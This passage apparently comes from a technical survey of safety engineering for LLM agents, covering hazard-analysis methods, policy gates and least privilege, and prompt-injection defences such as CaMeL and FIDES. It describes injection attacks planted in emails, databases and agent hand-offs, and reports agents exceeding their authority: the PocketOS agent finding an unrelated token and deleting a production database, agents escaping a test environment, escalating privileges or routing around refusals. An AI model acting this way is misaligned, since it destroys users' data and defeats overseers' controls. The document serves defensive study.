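3. **Agentic conduct:** the agent's actions violate authorisation, privacy, honesty or oversight requirements.
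4. **Network and governance:** the trouble lies in how several agents pass on work or in how an organisation supervises them.

A single incident can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity evaluations in which an agent found a network route out of its test environment (level 1), continued past the intended boundary (level 2) and affected real systems without authorisation (level 3), while the people running the evaluations had too little oversight of it (level 4). An investigator who stopped at the first level would close the network route but leave the other three problems unfixed.

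Their table for agents replaces the numerical scores with warning signs and controls. Three of its rows, slightly shortened, show how it works:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Ambiguous procedure, excess permissions, mistaken target, no rollback | Action outside the task's scope, access to credentials, attempted destructive call | Least privilege, independent check on actions, confirmation, rollback |
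| Tool or environment failure | 1–2 | Timeouts, changed interfaces, varying results | Spikes in tool errors, longer runs | Health monitoring, circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs), robust adapters |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | 2 | Memory that never expires or resolves conflicts | Reuse of old facts, recurring unsupported claims | Filtering of new entries, expiry, checks for contradictions, traceable deletion |

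The memory row is an example of joint analysis. An old note that Bob prefers to hear the reason for every change might come from a forgotten conversation or from an attacker. In either case, an expiry date limits how long the note can affect the agent.

### Likelihood in accidents and attacks

Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

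This works reasonably well for accidents that happen often enough to count, if the owner also records how much work the agent does. Pan and colleagues insist that a count of incidents cannot be converted to a rate without a measure of use, such as task-hours or tool calls.

An agent's past record is a poor guide to $P(\text{violation})$ under attack, because the attacker chooses the input and the number of attempts. A risk priority number based on that record can rank a serious attack too low. Suppose an analyst gives the planted invitation 9 for severity, 1 for occurrence, because it has never happened, and 5 for detection, for a product of 45. A clumsy greeting that appears in most emails might get 2, 9 and 4, for a product of 72, so the team would fix the greeting first. It is better to rank attacks by severity, who can reach the input, and how many attempts the design allows. A measured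 success rate is still useful if it is reported with the attack and the number of attempts that produced it.

Multiplying the scores is doubtful even for accidents. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 isn't twice a severity of 4. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets a product of 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first product by 64 but the second by only 24. A reviewer can keep the FMEA table without multiplying the scores.

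Leveson and Thomas go further and object to likelihood estimates for software in general, because software doesn't fail at random the way a worn part does. They give the example of an aircraft battery. Its manufacturer had determined that the cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They also say that real projects often dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when STPA had found plausible ways for them to occur.

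That objection is fair for a new agent, or for an old one with a new model, but too strong for an agent with a long record of similar tasks, where a measured error rate is informative. STPA avoids the problem by leaving likelihood out, but then the analyst can rank the findings only by the losses they lead to. A team with 50 findings and time to fix ten will probably want to know roughly how often the accidental ones occur.

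### Three methods on one hazard

In the calendar example, the hazard is that an email reveals event details to someone with no right to see them. An analyst using STPA would probably find the original leak, because giving the command is one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action and the diagram shows no feedback about privacy. The same analysis covers the missing notice to Bob. But the control structure shows functions, not physical arrangements, so the analyst could easily miss that the privacy labels and the email filter run on the same server.

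FMEA is better suited to that server. The analyst would list "times out" as a failure of the label service, then have to work out what the email filter does with an event that has no label. If the filter treats the event as public, the timeout causes a leak. The original leak is harder to find this way because every part worked as specified. The analyst would have to think of "reveals a title to the wrong person" as a way for the model to fail. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, has published slides that make a similar division, placing FMEA with systems that are unreliable but safe and STPA with those that are reliable but unsafe.

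A combined fault and attack tree has the leak at the top and two routes to it below. In one, the model includes the private title by mistake and the filter misses it. In the other, a planted instruction makes the model include the title and the filter misses it. Each route is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of events that is enough to cause the leak but would not be if any event were removed. Both routes require the filter to fail, so improving it helps against both accidents and attacks.

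The tree also shows where probabilities can be used safely. If the model makes the mistake in 1% of emails and the filter misses 5% of such mistakes, the accidental route has a probability of 0.05% per email, provided the two errors are independent. They may well not be, for example if the filter uses the same model and classifies the same titles as harmless. The 5% figure doesn't apply to the attack route, because the attacker will choose wording that the filter misses.

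A tree only explains a hazard that somebody has already identified. For an agent, it therefore makes sense to use STPA first to find the hazards and write the rules, then FMEA for tools and services with known failure modes. Trees are worth building for the few hazards that occur only when several safeguards fail together.

### Completeness, cost and disagreement

Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They give no figures and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops.

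A small experiment supports part of the claim. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees on three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then compared the software safety requirements that the groups wrote.

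| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements ("recall") | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced the most requirements but, contrary to the handbook, also took the longest. It took about 23% more time than FMEA and produced about 36% more requirements. The students were new to safety analysis, and experienced analysts might be faster.

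Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated each technique's "recall" by dividing its count of requirements by the total from all three techniques. The three figures add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the combined output and don't measure how many requirements all the groups missed. A group could also raise its share by listing many minor requirements. Because the students wrote joint reports, there were only three reports for each technique.

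Evidence from real incidents is less favourable to FMEA. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with incidents reported at the same hospitals. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of types the teams had not identified, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported kind of failure. STPA would have prompted an analyst to consider missed doses, since "not giving the command" is the first of the four types, but that doesn't prove a hospital team using STPA would have done better.

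The same study gives some evidence that analysts disagree. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 other professionals to comment, and only three replied. One of them named important failures that the teams had missed and thought that some failures deserved a much higher priority. The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often people had reported the failures. Staff don't report every mistake, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is another reason not to treat the scores as measurements.

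A team will finish only as much of any method as it has time for. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratios, the calendar agent's three tools give 12 unsafe control actions and 48 scenarios, which a small team could manage. A general-purpose office agent with 50 tools gives 200 unsafe control actions and 800 scenarios. Doshi and colleagues recommend narrow agents partly because precise safety requirements are hard to write for broad ones.

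FMEA has the same problem. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study in a children's and adolescents' hospital service, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed 8. They dropped 7 of the others because the participants had no time.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in the hundreds of table cells, but many of its entries may be wrong. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of a model's STPA entries were correct. Part of that work used GPT-4-generation models, so current models probably do better.

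Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that relies less on the model being thorough. Ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip a type. It can still leave a controller out of the diagram, in which case the software creates no slots for that controller.

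The average number of unsafe actions listed per system depended heavily on the model, ranging from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4 across three conventional systems. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a reviewer who used only one model couldn't tell how much the result depended on it.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the analysis tool itself, an approach they call *meta-STPA*. The hazards included invented safety standards, missing records of model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They derived 21 principles for the tool's output and 8 for its supporting infrastructure from these hazards. When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 output principles and all 8 infrastructure principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together recovered 12 and 3, respectively.

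These scores come from a keyword search, so they show whether the analysis mentioned a principle, not whether it reasoned about it correctly. They also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. In an early run, the tool seemed to recover more of the 8 principles when its prompt contained stronger instructions, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. In the repeat, the weaker pair of models recovered 6 of the 8 with no instructions and 3 with the full set. Further repeats suggested that most of the variation was noise.

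A team can reasonably use a model to draft the tables, preferably two models from different companies, and spend its own time on the losses and the control structure. Any document used in the analysis needs the same caution as the calendar agent's invitations. If a supplier's description of its plug-in contains an instruction to rate the plug-in as safe, the model drafting the tables might follow it.

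## Permissions and the gate in front of tools

The rules from a hazard analysis should follow *least privilege*, which means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. A *policy gate* enforces these rules. It is a check outside the model that every tool call must pass before it runs.

### One call through the gate

Suppose a software company runs two environments, production for its customers and staging for tests. A developer, Lena, asks a coding agent to fix a login error in staging. A few turns later, the model requests the deletion of vol-7, a storage volume (a virtual disk). The gate handles the request in seven steps:

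1. The harness attaches the identity "coding agent, working for Lena". The model doesn't supply this, because a model under an attacker's influence could claim to be an administrator.
2. The gate translates the tool call into an operation that its rules cover, here "delete a volume".
3. It reads the arguments, in this case the volume's name.
4. It looks up the target environment in the company's own inventory. The model may have written "staging" in its request, but vol-7 belongs to production.
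5. It looks for a rule that fits the identity, operation, arguments and environment. The agent may restart services in staging, but no rule lets it delete a production volume.
6. Without a matching rule, the gate refuses the call. Under other rules it might have allowed the call or held it for a person's approval.
7. It records the request, the decision and the reason.

The gate, not the agent, holds the credential for the cloud provider and uses it only for calls it approves. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, adds that the decision can also depend on context, such as the rate of similar requests. For example, one restart an hour may be normal, but fifty are not.

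Google built such gates for its own engineers before LLM agents existed, and Adkins and colleagues describe them in their book. Some command-line tools can stop several services at once if an engineer mistypes which machines they apply to, so engineers send these commands to a *Tool Proxy* instead of directly to the server. In Google's example, the proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to an administrators' group, waits for approval from someone in a second group, runs the command and returns the output. Except in emergencies, the servers accept administrative connections only from the proxy.

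Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod, the programme that includes the proxy, could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages Google evaluated. The programme also replaces manual changes with automation, so the proxy alone would account for less. Still, because the figure measures outages, it suggests that an access control can improve reliability considerably.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

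A simpler option is to write the rules into the model's instructions. The same model then has to interpret untrusted data and enforce its own limits, so an injection that misleads it can also disable the check.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers work at Redpanda, a data company that uses a gate of this kind in production. They ran four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of two business systems, first without rules, then with six rules in the prompt, then with the same rules and a gate. Their gate also removes protected data from tool results before the model receives them.

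| Outcome | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these three | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done without a leak or forbidden change | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

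The prompt made the models disclose less in their answers but did little to limit what they read or changed. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three models that had explicit lists of the tools they could use. In that study, a proxy outside the model reduced unauthorised calls to zero.

Despite the drop in fulfilled tasks, the experiment gives little evidence of how often a gate would obstruct ordinary work. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the gate was meant to refuse or hold, so even a perfect gate would have capped the score at 83%. Only five tasks were meant to pass unchanged, and the agents fulfilled 90% of those.

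Some information also leaked despite the gate. In four trials, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent could filter records by a hidden address without seeing it. It asked how many records matched "yara" and then "singh", and the counts revealed parts of the address.

Some tasks need permissions that nobody can predict at the start. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent mail to the user's workplace chat, so a language model proposes wider rules that allow reading mail and posting messages. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email,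 so the gate blocks the forwarding call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The model that proposes the rules could also fall for the injection. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent therefore applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A logic solver checks this condition, and any wider policy needs approval. Only 6% of updates needed it. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as the agent, even though Shi and colleagues approved every wider policy automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero.

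Newer models resist these attacks better even without the gate. Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 without it and 0.5% with it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks when Progent ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hand-written rules, but the model's own resistance probably explains part of that result.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gives its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

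The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday, April 24. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) dates his post April 25. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

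According to Crane, the agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, using an access token it had searched for and found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete volumes. A single call deleted the production volume, with no confirmation step. The same volume held its own backups, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the businesses had no record of their bookings.

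Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had access to the whole account and that the call took effect at once. Crane says that every Railway token had full authority, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, though he admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in an April 27 post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

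The agent's reason for making the call is the least certain part. When Crane asked for it afterwards, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other answer, so the explanation can be plausible without giving the real cause of the call.

| Step | Evidence | A change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
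| A credential fails in staging | Founder's account | Test the credential before the task starts |
| The agent chooses deletion as the fix | Founder's account and the agent's explanation | End the task at a login error and report it |
| It searches for a token and finds one | Founder's account; Railway confirms the token was on the machine | Run the agent where it can reach only staging credentials |
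| The token works on production volumes | Both accounts | Issue a token that can change only domains |
| One call deletes the volume | Both accounts | Refuse production deletions at a gate |
| The backups become unavailable too | Both accounts, which differ on whether any survived | Keep backups where the token can't delete them |

The fourth change may not have been available. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes for a team's own use are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to an operation. If the domains belonged to production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

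For the gate to work, PocketOS would also have had to block the agent's direct connections to Railway, as Google does for its servers. The agent made the call with curl, a general program for sending web requests, so a gate with a rule for a "delete volume" tool would have received only a shell command.

Nobody attacked PocketOS, but a planted instruction in its code could have led an agent to make the same call. The last four changes in the table would have worked equally well against such an attack. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway has since changed the call so that customers can undo the deletion for 48 hours. Previously, they could undo only deletions made through the dashboard.

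Agents often switch to higher-privilege tools after an ordinary fault. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools. Any of the six could do the job, but the low-privilege tools returned temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to a high-privilege tool after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. Six of the models used excessive privileges in more than 30% of tasks, and instructions in the prompt helped only a little. Keeping the low-privilege tools working is therefore also a security measure.

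### What tight permissions cost

Permissions can't be as precise as a user's intentions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to clean up a folder that contained some rubbish, two project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. A rule against deleting files there would have saved the credentials, but it would also have prevented the clean-up. In one test from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the strictest setting blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool.

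A refused agent may also look for another route. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) points out that this is the right response to a fault but not to a refusal. If a file-sharing tool crashes, the agent should be able to switch to an equivalent one. But if the gate refuses to make a document readable outside the company, and the agent does so anyway with a tool that no rule covers, it has bypassed the policy. The refusal should apply to the effect, whichever tool produces it, and the agent should stop and tell the user.

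A harness therefore needs to report faults and refusals differently and to have a stop condition for refusals. Urgency shouldn't override that condition. In a scenario from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a user about to enter a two-hour meeting asks an agent to submit code before a deadline, but the agent's access token doesn't work. Under the scoring rules, the deadline doesn't count as permission to use a colleague's token. The agent could ask the user to log in again, or report the problem and hand over the remaining steps.

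Agents waste fewer attempts when a refusal explains what is missing, such as the user's confirmation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares a gate that gives such explanations with one that only refuses. Explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose by two percentage points, which could be chance. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested explanations on 70 attack cases. Agents that received one finished the user's task after half of the refusals, more often than with a generic message or no message, and no attack succeeded.

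Explanations can help attackers too. Barrett and colleagues warn that detailed refusals let people reconstruct the policy and look for gaps, so they would give no reason to callers with few privileges. That rule is hard to apply to an agent because a trusted user and an attacker may both be influencing it. A reasonable compromise is to name the condition that would make the call legitimate, such as "the user must confirm this recipient", and never to suggest a different tool.

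Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats this as an unsolved problem and observes that agents typically have access to every tool, whether or not the task needs it. A gate that filters results also needs a description of what each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared their output format. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing both that each role has enough access for its work and that it has no more. Without the first test, a team may learn that a rule is too strict only when work stops.

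Since every call goes through the gate, it is also a single point of failure. Google runs several copies of its proxy and checks the reliability of the services the proxy depends on. Whether the gate should fail open or closed is a separate decision. The gate is also an attractive target. Google's proxy runs commands with the caller's authority, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't automatically gain high privileges. The gate at Lena's company holds a cloud credential, which should be as narrowly scoped as possible.

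Temporary access can reduce the pressure to loosen the rules permanently. For example, Lena could let the agent delete one named staging volume within the next hour. Barrett and colleagues note that records of temporary access also show which requests are common enough to justify a proper tool.

People need *breakglass* access, an emergency route around the authorisation system, for cases the rules didn't anticipate or when the gate wrongly refuses everything. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, allow it only from physically secured locations, monitor every use and test it regularly. A team at Google might review the past week's uses at its weekly meeting, where colleagues can spot an unusual one and ask why the normal tools weren't enough. The emergency credential should be kept out of the agent's reach, because the agent may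 otherwise find it the next time a login fails.

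## Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

A policy gate checks a tool call after the model has requested it. A developer can also design the agent so that text from outsiders can't influence which calls the model requests. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, base such designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can guarantee this, so each of their six patterns restricts the tasks an agent can perform.

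### Six design patterns

Suppose Nadia manages a block of flats. Her agent reads tenants' emails about repairs, looks up door codes and emails contractors. Anyone can write to the repairs address, so the emails are untrusted.

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates Nadia's request into an item on a fixed list, such as "send the plumber today's repairs", and ordinary code carries it out. The model never sees the results, so a tenant's email can't mislead it. However, the agent can't answer a question about an email or do anything the developer left off the list.

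A *plan-then-execute* agent writes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Here the plan is to read the repairs inbox and then email the plumber. A tenant's message can't add a call to the plan, but it can change the body of the email to the plumber. The agent also can't do tasks whose steps depend on what the emails contain. Even a short plan can be risky if outsiders' text can influence the arguments to its calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command, yet an injection makes it move sensitive files to a public network drive.

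With *map-reduce*, a separate model without tools reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the email reports a leak. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. A dishonest tenant can get their own email marked as a leak report, as they could by inventing a leak, but can't affect how the agent handles a neighbour's email. The agent may miss connections between emails, though, such as when three tenants describe the same burst pipe in different words.

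Simon Willison's *dual LLM* pattern uses a privileged model that plans and uses tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model might extract a flat number, which ordinary software stores under the name `FLAT`. The privileged model can request the door code for `FLAT` without seeing the number, and the software fills in the number when the call runs. The privileged model therefore can't base its next step on the number, and the number may still be false.

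*Code-then-execute* extends this to a program with loops and conditions. The agent can email the plumber about each leak and the electrician about each power cut, provided it wrote both branches in advance.

*Context-minimisation* protects against attacks in the user's own request or in text the user pasted into it. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to persuade it to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the harness deletes the request before the model writes its reply. The reply then can't reflect anything the query left out, such as a preference for a short answer.

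Some of these restrictions also prevent accidents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a file assistant with a full command line might delete many files even without an attack, which a fixed list of safe actions would prevent. Other restrictions make the agent less reliable. An agent that queries a database under plan-then-execute can't check whether the results answer the question. A coding agent that sees only a strictly formatted summary of outside code loses the explanations and examples a programmer would use.

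A fixed plan is easier to audit than an open loop because a reviewer can read it before anything runs and compare it with earlier plans. It is repeatable only if the harness saves and reuses it, since the model may write a different plan for the same request next time.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

The patterns control which text reaches the planning model. Information-flow control, the approach behind the calendar agent's privacy rule, adds labels that follow each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced it.

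When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both inputs were:

$$(R_1, I_1) \sqcup (R_2, I_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\; I_1 \sqcup I_2)$$

Here $R$ is the set of readers and $I$ is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), with $T \sqcup U = U$. Suppose a tenant, Ivo, reports a leaking tap:

| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
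|---|---|---|
| Ivo's email about the tap | Ivo, Nadia, the plumber | Untrusted |
| Door code from Nadia's records | Ivo, Nadia | Trusted |
| Message containing both | Ivo, Nadia | Untrusted |

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it may read it, so it stops the agent from sending the combined message to the plumber. A message about the tap alone passes the confidentiality policy but fails the integrity policy, because Ivo's text is untrusted. A finer rule would require only the call and the recipient to be trusted. The plumber could then receive Ivo's description, but Ivo's email couldn't change where the message goes.

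If the plumber needs the code to get in, the label on it is too strict and the repair doesn't happen. But if Nadia lists every contractor as a reader, an injection can send the code to any of them. Doshi and colleagues observe that labels are often laborious to produce by hand and unreliable when software infers them. Labeling was easier in Costa and colleagues' tests than in a real deployment because they knew the benchmark's attacks in advance and marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it.

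Data labelled as trusted can still be wrong. If Nadia typed the wrong code into her records, the code would still be trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that when a disclosure breaks the confidentiality policy in a fully trusted context, one can assume it was intentional. That is reasonable for attacks, but it would also treat accidental disclosures as intentional, such as the calendar agent's email about a medical appointment.

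Labels on data also don't cover everything an observer can infer. If the agent calls the locksmith only when a tenant has lost a key, the call itself reveals the loss. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis of several agent designs, found a similar leak in refusals. An attacker who could see refused requests and their arguments learned something about private notes, while one who saw only the refused tool's name learned nothing.

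### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines a dual LLM with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. If Nadia asks it to send the plumber every leak reported today, it proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model reads her request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the emails.
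3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns structured data such as a flat number and a description.
4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and carries these labels over to anything the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

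If Ivo's email contains an instruction to send out every door code, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It might corrupt the description of the leak, but the program contains no call that fetches door codes.

CaMeL's security results are strong, but it finishes far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reran CaMeL on the AgentDojo tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49.

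Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing that output. When Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they had to add a description of the output format to every tool. A company can do this for its own tools with modest effort, but most public tools don't declare an output format.

Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads are a harder problem. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 such tasks. For example, the agent might need a one-time code from an email or reach a checkout page that requires it to log in first. Without defences, three commercial models completed 52–60% of the tasks. With CaMeL, those three models and an open one completed none and no attacks succeeded, which are the same scores an agent that did nothing would get.

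How much this matters depends on the tasks. Li and colleagues count 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing such replanning, whereas the percentages in Costa and colleagues' paper imply that about 20 depend on data. The counts probably differ because the definitions do, since a program with an "if" statement can handle some data-dependent tasks without a new plan. A team could sort a month of its own requests in the same way before choosing CaMeL.

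### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after the previous one has finished. It hides only the data that would change the conversation's label. Suppose a user asks it to read their last three emails and, if one requests a meeting, to create the calendar event:

1. The model requests the emails. The harness shows it the trusted fields, but stores each untrusted one in a variable and shows only the variable's name.
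2. The model asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The model reads the answer. An outsider may have influenced it, but one bit has little room for an instruction, so a policy can accept it.
4. The model asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which stays hidden.
5. The model requests a calendar event using that variable. The harness fills in the details and checks the call against the policy before it runs.

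An attacker can still invent a meeting but can't turn the request into a payment. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary loop, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The tests didn't cover the restricted answers in step 2.

The percentage of tasks completed without an attack varied a good deal:

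| AgentDojo area | Ordinary loop | Ordinary loop with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Policies greatly reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent loop can complete, because one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted and blocks most later actions. FIDES recovers some of that loss in three areas. In travel, many tools were allowed to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the variables mainly gave GPT-4o more ways to make mistakes. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

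Some of the remaining failures occur because the policies work as designed. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but the policies block most actions after the agent has read an untrusted file.

Hiding text can also lead an agent to decide on partial evidence. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, so the model saw only fields such as amounts and dates. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy correctly allowed the change, because no untrusted text had influenced it. But if the description was "rent", the change was unnecessary. A reviewer should therefore check what information a design hides from the planner, in addition to which attacks it blocks.

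### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so it may block a step when the task is already partly done. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before anything runs. It translates the program into a diagram of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the path back to the model, which can repair the plan.

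Some of these rules concern reliability. Nikolaou and colleagues used a security agent that had to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and had to resolve or escalate any ticket it opened. In one test, a user in a hurry asked the agent to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. In other tests, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had designed those plans to test for problems that CaMeL's rules don't cover, so the comparison shows a difference in scope more than in quality. A plan check also can't determine whether the ticket system will be working when the agent needs it.

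CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. Each ran CaMeL. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent kept that text out of its own plan, but included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and added the email.

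Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL alone, and none with the fix. The benefit depended on the model, since even without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate for these two models by 13.4 percentage points on average, and the fix lowered it by about one more point.

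On those figures alone, a team using a current model might not find CaMeL worth using. But the tests used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as proof of general robustness, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model tested. The case for CaMeL is strongest where one successful attack would do serious harm and the tasks are routine.

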